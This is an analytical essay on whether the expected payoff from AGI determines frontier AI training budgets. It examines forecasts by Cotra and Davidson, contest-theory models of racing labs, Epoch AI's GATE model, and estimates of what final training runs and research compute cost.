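# Does the expected payoff from AGI determine how much is spent on training frontier AI?

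## The claim that spending follows the expected value of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable cognitive work that people do. Whoever builds it first might earn an enormous amount of money, and a handful of companies already spend billions of dollars a year on training more capable models. Many forecasts of AI progress assume that developers decide how much to spend on training based on what AGI would be worth to them and their chance of getting it. We will call this assumption the *expected-payoff hypothesis*.

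Writers define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses a stricter definition, covering virtually every task that people do with their brains or could do remotely. AGI under a looser definition would arrive sooner and be less valuable, so an estimate of AGI's expected value means little without a definition.

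### Terms

A model learns through training, which Holden Karnofsky compares to a massive amount of trial and error in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*. The *final training run* is the computation that produces a released model. *Research compute* is the computing used before that for experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. *Training spending* covers both, but not the cost of running finished models for users, which is also large. According to the EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users.

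*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It only partly overlaps with training spending. A company may buy chips and use them mainly to answer customers' questions, or it may rent chips and train a model with hardly any capex of its own.

*Expected value* is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer thinks a $10 billion training programme has a 2 per cent chance of producing AGI, and that AGI would bring the company $1 trillion. The expected value is 0.02 × $1 trillion, or $20 billion, twice the cost. By this measure the bet is a good one, even though it has a 98 per cent chance of losing the whole $10 billion. The $1 trillion is the developer's own gain. AGI might be worth far more to the world, and the fraction its developer would keep, the *captured share*, affects the expected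 value as much as the probability does.

### Where forecasters use the assumption

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation such a model would need. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, whether a developer could pay for it depended on better algorithms, cheaper computing and willingness to spend. Cotra's best guess was about a 46 per cent chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050.

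Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected the passages in which Cotra estimated spending on training runs. Cotra guessed that the largest run of 2020 had cost perhaps $2 million to $8 million, and that spending would then double about every six months and reach $1 billion in 2025. After that, the prospect of a transformative model would provide "an enormous incentive" to spend, and the remaining question was how much money a company could obtain. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. A large technology company might also borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. Cotra concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions on a project by about 2040, with $100 billion going to the final run after allowing for salaries, data and smaller experiments. Spending would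 therefore double roughly every two years between 2025 and 2040.

Cotra also assumed that no run would cost more than 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy. She compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 per cent of one year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years.

Cotra's forecast makes very little use of the value of AGI in calculating spending. The value has to be large enough that companies would want to spend whatever they could raise. Cotra then estimated that amount from their cash balances and borrowing limits.

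Something similar happens in Davidson's model, which estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The answer is about three years, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson argued that even systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, at a time when AI investment stood in the tens of billions. He therefore thought that governments, investors and chipmakers were underrating AI and would at some point "wake up", after which investment would climb as fast as physically possible, towards trillions of dollars a year.

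Davidson guessed that world spending on AI computation could grow at 22 per cent a year, based on the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Spending on the largest training run could grow faster for a while as the run took a bigger share of the world's chips. This added 75 percentage points at first, for a total of 97 per cent, which with continuous compounding multiplies spending by about 2.6 each year. Once that share could rise no further, growth would fall back to 22 per cent. Davidson called these numbers wild guesses. The central guess for spending on the largest run in 2030 was about $4 billion, in line with Cotra's path.

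According to the race argument, if several companies each believe that the first to reach AGI will take most of the gains, each has a reason to outspend the others. Two rivals with equal chances at a $1 trillion prize each hold an expected prize of $500 billion, so neither has much reason to stop at $10 billion if the other might go to $20 billion. This argument does not depend on estimates of cash or chips. The investor David Cahn (2025) argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only AGI could justify the data centres that companies were then proposing. The race argument also has a version for governments. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a programme whose computing budget takes the same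 share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

### How the spending assumptions have fared

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion final training run in 2025 now looks somewhat early. The EA Crux Project's table puts GPT-4, from 2023, at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2024, at $191 million. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the hardware and energy cost of frontier final runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace, the largest run of 2025 would have cost a little under half a billion dollars. Cotra's forecast for whole projects was better. Cotra's report expected a project to cost two to ten times as much as its final run, which implied a total of $2 billion to $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI's spending on training compute was already within that range in 2024, at $3 billion.

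People who reasoned from recent budgets did worse. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked 169 forecasters questions, including how much the largest AI experiment would cost. One team's median forecast for 2024 was $25 million. Some participants pointed out that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years and that Meta and Google were cutting back. Hadshar noted that some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong by 2023.

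This is only weak evidence for starting from the incentive, as Cotra did. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a surge in revenue or investor enthusiasm would also have made the low forecasts wrong.

Davidson's $4 billion for 2030 looks low. If the cost of final training runs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Gemini Ultra's, it would pass $4 billion by 2028. Alexander reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Spending is only one part of that growth, so this error alone does not show that either of them misjudged how much developers were willing to pay.

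TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) reports an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Cotra had not expected a project on that scale until around 2040. But most of this money pays for data centres that serve every use of AI, so it is weak evidence about the 1 per cent ceiling on a single run.

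### Three versions of the hypothesis

The *level version* holds that a developer spends the amount that maximises its expected payoff, stopping when another dollar would raise the expected value of AGI by less than a dollar. Spending far above or below that amount would count against this version. But the right amount depends on beliefs that outsiders cannot see. A budget of $10 billion might be right for a company that thinks AGI unlikely and far too small for one that thinks it nearly certain, so anyone who chooses the probability after seeing the budget can justify any amount. A fair test uses other evidence to set the probability and the captured share before looking at the budget. Sometimes actual spending is so far from the predicted amount that the exact estimates hardly matter. For example, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the GATE model puts the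 best worldwide AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the sum promised for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

In the *proportional version* of the claim, developers may spend far less than the ideal amount, but their spending scales with the payoff. If the expected value of AGI to a company doubles, its training budget doubles too. Two companies that have the same beliefs and would capture the same share of AGI's value should therefore have similar budgets, even if one has ten times the other's revenue. Budgets that tracked revenue or cash rather than beliefs would be evidence against this version, as would a tenfold jump in the expected payoff that raised budgets by only half.

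The *directional version* claims only that spending rises and falls with the expected payoff. Spending that climbed while the prospects for AGI got worse would count against it, and Cahn thought this was happening in 2025. Planned data centres kept growing while prominent researchers and executives, including Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Andrej Karpathy, sounded more cautious about how soon AGI would come. But public remarks by a few well-known people are a rough guide to what the companies believed, and larger surveys of AI researchers had shifted towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between a 2022 survey and the next one.

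A simultaneous rise in spending and the expected payoff from AGI would not show much about whether the payoff determines the spending. Better models make AGI look closer and also sell more subscriptions, so the expected payoff, revenue and investors' enthusiasm tend to rise together. Cases where these factors move separately are more useful, such as a credit squeeze that leaves everyone's opinion of AGI unchanged.

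### What developers do and what they should do

All three versions of the claim describe what developers do, not what they should do. Someone could think that OpenAI should spend ten times as much because of the expected value, but that it never will because nobody would lend it the money. What a developer should spend also depends on whose interests count, since a budget that is right for a company's shareholders can be wrong for everyone else who bears the risks of the technology. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between their model and reality as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but add that the harms AI development imposes on others weigh against that conclusion.

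Davidson infers the descriptive claim from the normative one, arguing that investors and governments underrate AI, so their spending will surge once they notice. This conclusion holds only if they do notice and are able to act on it.

### Rival explanations

Several other things could set the level of training spending.

The simplest alternative explanation is that developers spend what their products earn, or what they expect them to earn within a few years. Cotra thought that promising research results or very modest commercial value could be enough for companies to reach training runs of a few hundred million dollars, which leaves open what larger runs would require. If revenue determines spending, training budgets should follow sales even when nobody's view of AGI has changed.

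Available finance is another limit on spending. A company may want to spend more, with good reason, but run out of cash, lenders or willing shareholders. Budgets would then shrink when markets tighten, even if the long-term prospects were good.

A company may also raise its budget because a competitor has just done so, to avoid losing customers and staff. This requires no belief in AGI, since companies match each other's spending to compete for ordinary market share too, but it is easy to confuse with the race for AGI.

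Physical supply could also hold spending down, because developers cannot immediately buy chips, electricity or buildings that do not exist yet. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says a data centre typically takes one to two years to build, although xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Finally, rules such as export controls, building permits and conditions on releasing models can change how much a developer is able to spend, or what it gains by spending.

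These explanations can be true together. Even where one of them sets the limit on spending, the payoff can matter because it explains why developers spend up to that limit. We can tell the explanations apart by how spending responds when the payoff changes. If the expected value of AGI halved and every developer kept the same budget because each was already spending all it could raise, finance would be setting the level of spending.

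### Why forecasts depend on the answer

In Davidson's method, the time needed to reach a more capable system depends heavily on how fast spending grows. That time is the required increase in effective compute divided by the combined growth rates of spending, computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. In the worked example, these grow at 30, 40 and 40 per cent a year, 110 per cent in all, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. If spending stops growing, the total falls to 80 per cent and the increase takes about 17 years. If spending grows at the 97 per cent a year that Davidson expected after a wake-up, it takes less than 8 years, assuming that pace could last that long.

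When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament superforecasters' answers on spending, hardware prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave a 35 per cent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2070. Cotra's own estimate was 46 per cent by 2050.

Forecasters who treat spending as evidence about AGI also risk counting the same belief twice. Sarma and colleagues list capital investment among the useful forecasting inputs because it reflects informed bets by people with money at stake. If the expected-payoff hypothesis is right, an observer can infer from heavy spending something about how near those people think AGI is. The observer can infer much less if revenue or rivalry drives the spending. A forecaster who assumes that belief in AGI will raise spending cannot then use the higher spending as new evidence that the belief was correct.

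## What a developer maximising expected payoff would spend

A short formula gives the budget that the level version of the hypothesis predicts. Let V be the total value of AGI in dollars and s the captured share, so that s·V is the developer's *prize*, the amount it would keep. Let x be its training spending and p(x) the chance that spending x wins the prize. The developer wants the largest possible value of

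p(x) · s · V − x

which is its expected winnings minus its costs. The formula assumes that the developer can raise any sum it likes and does not mind the risk of going bankrupt.

An extra dollar raises the chance of success by p′(x), the slope of the curve p(x) at the current budget. That increase is worth p′(x)·s·V to the developer, which should keep spending as long as this is more than a dollar. The best budget is the one at which p′(x)·s·V = 1.

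A developer can therefore spend too much even when the expected payoff exceeds the total cost. In the earlier example, a 2 per cent chance at $1 trillion was well worth $10 billion. But if $9 billion would have bought a 1.95 per cent chance, the last $1 billion added only 0.05 percentage points, worth $500 million, and the developer should not have spent it. A huge prize also does not justify a larger budget if more money would not improve the odds, for example because progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

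The prediction depends on the shape of p(x). There are no finished AGI projects to estimate it from, so the best anyone can do is work out what different shapes imply.

### A developer without rivals

Suppose only one company is trying to build AGI, and each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. Then p(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k), where k measures how hard AGI is to build. Spending k gives a 63 per cent chance of success, and spending 3k gives 95 per cent. The best budget is x = k·ln(sV/k).

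If k is $100 billion and the prize is $10 trillion, the developer should spend about $460 billion. If the prize is $100 trillion, it should spend about $690 billion. A tenfold increase in the prize raises the budget by only half because the first $460 billion already buys a 99 per cent chance of success, and the larger prize only makes it worth reducing the remaining 1 per cent chance of failure. Every doubling of the prize adds $69 billion to the budget.

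How hard AGI is to build matters more here than how much it is worth. If AGI were ten times harder to build, with k at $1 trillion, a developer with a $10 trillion prize should spend $2.3 trillion, five times as much as before. If k were above $10 trillion, the developer should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would return less than a dollar. The best budget is very sensitive to the prize when the prize is only slightly larger than k. With k at $100 billion, doubling the prize from $110 billion to $220 billion raises the best budget from about $10 billion to $79 billion.

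The opposite happens if success is still unlikely and its probability rises as a power of spending, p(x) = A·x^a, with a between 0 and 1. The best budget is then (a·A·sV)^(1/(1 − a)). The exponent 1/(1 − a) is greater than 1, so spending rises more than proportionally with the prize.

For example, suppose a is one half and spending $100 billion gives a 10 per cent chance of success. A developer with a $1 trillion prize should spend $25 billion, which gives it a 5 per cent chance. With a $2 trillion prize it should spend $100 billion, and with a $10 trillion prize $2.5 trillion. Doubling the prize justifies four times the budget because quadrupling the budget only halves what another dollar adds to the chance of success. Success becomes certain at a budget of $10 trillion, so the budget stays there for any prize above $20 trillion.

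On another curve, each doubling of spending adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, and a lone developer's budget is exactly proportional to its prize. Someone could reasonably believe in such a curve. Epoch AI, using Cotra's report, gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations for the computation needed for AGI. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, every tenfold increase in computation adds 12.5 percentage points once a run is large enough to reach the range. A developer that could buy computation at a constant price should then spend about 5 per cent of its prize.

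In all these cases, the best budget equals the expected winnings, p·sV, multiplied by the elasticity of the chance of success, which is the percentage by which that chance rises when spending rises by 1 per cent. In the square-root example the elasticity is always one half, so the developer spends $25 billion when its expected winnings are $50 billion, and $2.5 trillion when they are $5 trillion. Its spending is proportional to its expected winnings but rises with the square of the prize, because a larger budget also raises the probability of success. So even if companies spend a constant fraction of their expected winnings, doubling the value of AGI would not necessarily double what they spend.

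### Developers racing each other

When developers compete, each one's spending lowers the others' chances of winning. Economists call a competition a *contest* if every entrant pays its own costs and the reward goes only or mainly to the winner. In the version Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if each dollar bought one lottery ticket.

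If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its chance of winning is x/(x + Y), and its next dollar raises that chance by Y/(x + Y)². The firm should keep spending until its next dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when sV·Y/(x + Y)² = 1, where sV is the prize. If all n firms are identical, each should therefore spend (n − 1)·sV/n². Two firms racing for $1 trillion should each spend $250 billion, while five should each spend $160 billion, or $800 billion in total. If the prize doubles, so does every budget.

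In the Tullock contest, as in the race argument, neither of two equal rivals should stop at $10 billion. But in the Tullock contest each firm should stop at half its expected prize, because beyond that another dollar raises its chance of winning by too little to be worth spending.

In this model, spending is proportional to the prize because only relative spending affects a firm's odds. If the prize and all the budgets double, the odds stay the same, and the last dollar each firm spends still adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. Total spending has no effect on whether AGI arrives, since some firm always wins. With only one firm, the formula gives a budget of zero, because that firm wins however little it spends.

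*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) gives a reason to treat a technology race as this kind of lottery. Suppose a firm's chance of making a discovery in any given month is proportional to what it invested. A firm that invests twice as much as a rival is then twice as likely to be first. If firms are also so patient that they hardly care when the discovery is made, their payoffs are the same as in Tullock's contest. AI companies probably do care, because AGI in 2028 would start earning money sooner than AGI in 2035. If so, spending is no longer exactly proportional to the prize.

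The ratio of total spending to the prize is called *rent dissipation*. It is one half in a Tullock contest with two firms and four fifths with five. Early writers expected competitors to spend as much as the prize was worth, but in later strategic models they spend less. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) extends this result to contests with a series of battles, which are closer to how AI companies release one model after another. Expected total spending in these contests is always below the prize, but its upper limit approaches the prize as the shortest route to victory gets longer.

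Spending also depends on the order in which firms commit their money. In *Optimal Sequential Contests*, firms enter one after another and see what earlier firms have spent. Five to ten such firms together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth, and it would take far more firms to do so if they all chose at once. The early firms also spend the most. So identical companies with identical beliefs could have very different budgets just because one committed its money first, which makes differences between budgets a poor test of the proportional version.

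In an *all-pay auction*, everyone pays and the highest spender is certain to win. A firm's budget cannot be predictable, because a rival that knew the firm would spend $400 billion on a $1 trillion prize could spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, two equal firms each choose a budget at random, with every amount from zero to $1 trillion equally likely. Each spends $500 billion on average, so their combined spending equals the prize on average, but is sometimes nearly twice that. Average spending is proportional to the prize, but a single budget is very weak evidence of what the firm thought the prize was worth.

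On the Empiricrafting podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economist Seth Benzell compared the AI race to an all-pay auction. The comparison is a little too strong, since a lab with a smaller budget can still win by having a better idea. The Tullock contest allows for this kind of luck.

### What the losers get

If the losers also receive something, spending depends on the gap between winning and losing. Suppose that two companies will share $1 trillion, with $600 billion going to the first to build AGI and $400 billion to the second. The gap is $200 billion, so in a Tullock contest each should spend $50 billion. That is a fifth of what each would spend if the winner took everything, even though AGI is worth the same in both cases.

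Losing can also be worse than getting nothing. An established company might expect a rival's AGI to destroy its existing business. If winning is worth $1 trillion and losing costs $500 billion, the gap is $1.5 trillion and each of two firms should spend $375 billion. Each then has an expected loss of $125 billion, so both would prefer that the race had never started. But neither can do better by dropping out, because that would mean losing $500 billion for certain.

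*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap in a race where AGI could also cause a catastrophe for everyone. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. A large enough commitment to share the prize eliminates this region. Firms could make such a commitment with a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

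Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much of the pressure to race comes from competition between labs. In Gan's model, three labs choose what share of their computing to use for research on more capable models, and faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. When the labs put half their computing into research, the monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. One more month of delay would lower this hazard by 0.083. If a lab were influenced only by impatience and by bearing just part of the risk it creates, it would refuse the delay only if the reduction were less than 0.0075. The desire to beat the other labs has to explain the rest of its reluctance to delay.

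But Gan chose the strength of the rivalry so that the labs would put half their computing into research. The result shows how strong the rivalry would have to be if labs were maximising their payoffs and racing at this speed, but it is not evidence that they are. In some variants, such as a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of rivalry produces the assumed behaviour.

In a Tullock contest, each firm spends less as more firms enter, but in Gan's model, extra labs can make each lab race harder because each bears a smaller share of the danger. So the effect of more competitors on each developer's budget depends on what else the developers share besides the prize.

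### When spending is proportional to the prize

The table gives the best budget for one developer under four of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Prize of $1 trillion | Prize of $10 trillion | Prize of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals; exponential curve with k = $100 billion | $230 billion | $460 billion | $690 billion |
| No rivals; square-root curve, $100 billion buys a 10 per cent chance | $25 billion | $2.5 trillion | $10 trillion |
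| No rivals; each tenfold increase adds 12.5 percentage points | $54 billion | $540 billion | $5.4 trillion |
| Tullock contest between five firms | $160 billion | $1.6 trillion | $16 trillion |

Spending is proportional to the expected payoff only in the last two rows. Proportional spending therefore requires developers to have a particular belief about the returns to spending, or to be in a race where only relative spending matters. The structure of the race must also stay the same as the prize grows. If a prize of $1 trillion attracts two firms and a prize of $2 trillion attracts five, each firm's budget rises by 28 per cent, from $250 billion to $320 billion, while the industry's total more than triples.

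A dollar must also buy as much progress at a large scale as at a small one. In one of the models in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), the cost of effort rises with its square and luck partly determines who wins. Doubling the award doubles effort and quadruples spending. If the award is large enough, the contestants together spend more than all the prizes are worth.

Finally, the captured share has to stay the same. If AGI is worth $200 trillion instead of $100 trillion, but the developer expects to keep 5 per cent of it instead of 10, its prize is still $10 trillion and its budget should not change. The share s could easily fall as V rises, because customers keep part of the value of any product, rivals with similar models push prices down, and a government might tax a company with trillions of dollars in profits far more heavily than one with billions. Spending would then grow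 more slowly than the value of AGI, even if it rose in proportion to the developer's own prize.

### How the GATE model works

These formulas cover one decision at one moment. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), calculates how much the whole world should invest in AI each year. It treats the economy as a loop with four steps.

The first step turns money into computing. The world can buy chips and the factories that make them, or pay for research on chips and algorithms. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs only improve chips bought later. By default, the cost of a very fast expansion rises with roughly the fourth power of its speed, and about 30 per cent of the stock of computing wears out each year.

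The computing then goes towards automating tasks, with some used to train an ever larger model and the rest to run existing models. Epoch AI assumes that machines can already do 10 per cent of the tasks in the economy. That share starts to rise when training reaches roughly 10^30.5 effective operations, and it reaches 100 per cent at 10^36.5, the central estimate from Cotra's report. The largest run at the start of the simulation used about 5 × 10^25. At the assumed price of chips, a year's world output would buy only enough chips for about 10^32 operations a year, so full automation has to wait until computing is cheaper and the stock has built up.

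Automation then raises output. Each running copy of a model acts as a digital worker, and more computing power allows more copies to run. But tasks depend on one another, so the work that only people can do limits the gain from automating the rest. With the default settings, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks would less than double the economy's combined labour input.

The last step is reinvestment. A richer world can put more money into AI while still consuming more, and the loop starts again. The split between investment and consumption is decided by a *social planner*, an imaginary ruler that economists use to work out what would be best for everyone. GATE's planner controls the whole economy and chooses the path that gives an average household the most satisfaction from consumption over time, counting next year's satisfaction about 5 per cent less than this year's.

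### The $25 trillion result

With the default settings, the planner puts 24 per cent of world output into AI in 2025, which is the $25 trillion that Potlogea and Ho reported. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do much of their work, so reaching full automation even one year sooner is worth an enormous amount. The default settings also assume that every task can be automated, according to Epoch AI's documentation. This means p in the formula is already 1, and the spending brings automation sooner without making it more likely.

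Epoch AI never presented this as a forecast. When it announced the model, *GATE* (2025), in March 2025, it gave a similar figure, about 20 per cent of world output, and called it unrealistic. It advised people to use the model for general patterns, not exact numbers. In the same simulations, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

The $25 trillion also covers much more than training, including chip factories, data centres and computers that run finished models.

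Epoch AI built two optional additions that make the planner behave a little more like real investors. One is an *R&D wedge*, which makes research look less rewarding than it is, because companies usually capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The other is uncertainty about how much work AI will be able to do. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and gave the planner a 50 per cent chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks. The wedge alone barely changed AI investment in the first year, but the two additions together cut it from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent.

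The captured share may still matter despite this result, because the wedge reduces only the apparent returns to research on chips and algorithms. The planner still collects all the benefits of building data centres and running models, which is probably why the total hardly moved. In the formula at the start of this section, the captured share s reduces the entire prize. A company that expected to keep 5 per cent of the value of AGI would face a prize 95 per cent smaller than the planner's, a much bigger reduction than the wedge makes.

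The drop to 15 per cent is more interesting, because a planner with only an even chance of getting past 30 per cent automation still invests more than three fifths as much as one certain of full automation. Thirty per cent automation is worth a lot, and achieving it requires many of the same chips. So in GATE, investment seems to fall less than one might expect when the outlook for AGI gets worse, though two settings are not enough to establish a general rule.

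### Why a planner is a poor guide to a company

The planner in GATE faces a different problem from a developer. It counts benefits to everyone, has no competitors, and can use the entire world's output without persuading any lender. *GATE* lists the lack of market structure and strategic behaviour among its main limitations. Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

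There is no simple way to convert the planner's answer into a company's. Suppose a company keeps one twentieth of the value of AGI. If spending is proportional to the prize, it should spend one twentieth of what it would if it kept everything. On the exponential curve, with k at $100 billion, it should spend only $300 billion less, which is a small cut to a budget of trillions but would eliminate a budget of $300 billion. GATE cannot be used to determine which relationship is closer to the truth.

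So the gap between $25 trillion and actual investment is evidence against the view that the world invests the amount that would be best for it, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI or Google maximises its own expected payoff.

Potlogea and Ho do not think imperfect capture explains the whole gap, and they offer several other possibilities. Investors may expect future rules to slow the adoption of AI, or governments to tax away unusually large profits. Nobody knows how much automating physical work, which needs robots, will cost. Investors may also dislike bets with unknown odds, assume the future will resemble the past, or copy one another. Or the model may be wrong in some important way that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause.

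Some of these explanations fit the expected-payoff hypothesis and others contradict it. A company that spends less because heavy future taxes would lower its captured share is still maximising its expected payoff, but an investor who ignores AGI out of habit is not. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which kind of explanation is correct.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called the planner a reasonable place to start but wanted the model to include *wedges*, which are taxes, subsidies and other forces that push real investment above or below the planner's choice. When the winner takes most of the market, companies may overinvest for a while to get a stronger claim on future monopoly profits, which works like a subsidy. AI companies also do not bear all of the harm they might cause, such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons. Golub therefore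 thought it was not obvious that the world spends too little on AI research.

Golub also criticised the fixed relationship between human and AI work in the model. A system that makes experienced workers more productive today might replace them later. If so, the payoff from more AI would change over time, and so would the best level of investment.

In the Empiricrafting episode, Benzell and the co-host Andrey Fradkin disagreed about which distortion is larger. Fradkin guessed that companies underinvest overall because the difficulty of capturing the gains matters more than the race. Benzell stressed that several labs train similar models, while a planner would train each one only once, and suggested dividing GATE's training figures by five to account for the leading labs. The world could therefore spend a lot on training and still get less progress from it than GATE implies.

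Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, had the opposite complaint from the economists. Greenblatt thought it effectively ignores superhuman AI, which could speed up research or find faster ways to build chips. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less dramatic than the takeoff Greenblatt considered most likely. A planner who expected superhuman AI might invest even more than $25 trillion, which would widen the gap. Greenblatt also noted that the model does not separate out the computing that companies use for AI experiments, so its training spending leaves out research compute. Greenblatt believed companies used more computing for experiments than for training or useful work.

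The 24 per cent figure also depends heavily on the modelled household's willingness to save. Benzell said that the household's preferences mainly serve to set the saving rate, and had advised Epoch AI to let users choose that rate directly. Governments can change the saving rate by running larger deficits, and Fradkin noted that a state-run AGI project would produce a very different rate of investment. In GATE, a household less willing to give up consumption now would invest less in AI even if AGI were just as valuable and just as close.

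## What the money is spent on: training runs, research and data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected their combined capital expenditure for 2026 to reach roughly $740 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a computing bill of $9.9 billion in the third quarter of that year, but most of the models it released in 2026 probably cost only a few hundred million dollars each to train. Writers use all three numbers to measure company spending on the pursuit of AGI, and whether the expected-payoff hypothesis looks right or badly wrong can depend on which one they choose.

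The hypothesis is about training spending, meaning final training runs plus research compute. A developer's *compute bill* is larger because it also covers running models for customers. The capex of *hyperscalers*, the companies that own very large data centres, is much larger again, but it counts every chip they buy, whoever uses it.

### The cost of one final run

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a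 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

Two Epoch AI researchers, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into dollars:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

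Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so their utilisation, the fraction of peak speed they achieve, is well below 1. Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs $225 million. Under their full set of assumptions, the cost ranges from $120 million to $560 million.

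Reinforcement learning makes a run more expensive than this because its chip utilisation is lower. If half of the operations were for reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the cost would rise to about $390 million. These figures are rough because Denain and Wu chose their assumptions for Chinese developers using Nvidia's H800 chip, whereas Anthropic uses several other kinds of chip.

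Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost roughly $400 million. It based the estimate on the size of the data centre. It assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and took the middle of those ranges.

Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so it may not apply to the largest one. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov said that training Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably had too. Other developers may also train on a larger scale. McCandlish believed that Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

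Even so, the disclosure is hard to reconcile with a simple extrapolation of past costs. If costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year since Gemini Ultra, the largest run of 2026 would have cost about $1.1 billion. A typical Claude model seems to have cost a fifth to a third of that, and some of those models were at the frontier. A typical run cost only about a thousandth of Cotra's ceiling of 1 per cent of GDP, which would be about $300 billion in the United States today.

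### Research compute

OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and training in 2024 as on the final runs of the models it released. The $3 billion we gave earlier for its training compute that year excludes what OpenAI called research compute. OpenAI reported a research expense of $1 billion, but it was spreading this cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion on research and training in total. Final runs accounted for only about half a billion of this, most of it for GPT-4.5.

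The rest paid for experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before a large training run, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI based these numbers on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter of 2024.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's research and training compute and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The three companies therefore spent about four to ten times as much on all research and training compute as on final runs alone. This is roughly the range Cotra expected for a single project, although each company was training several models.

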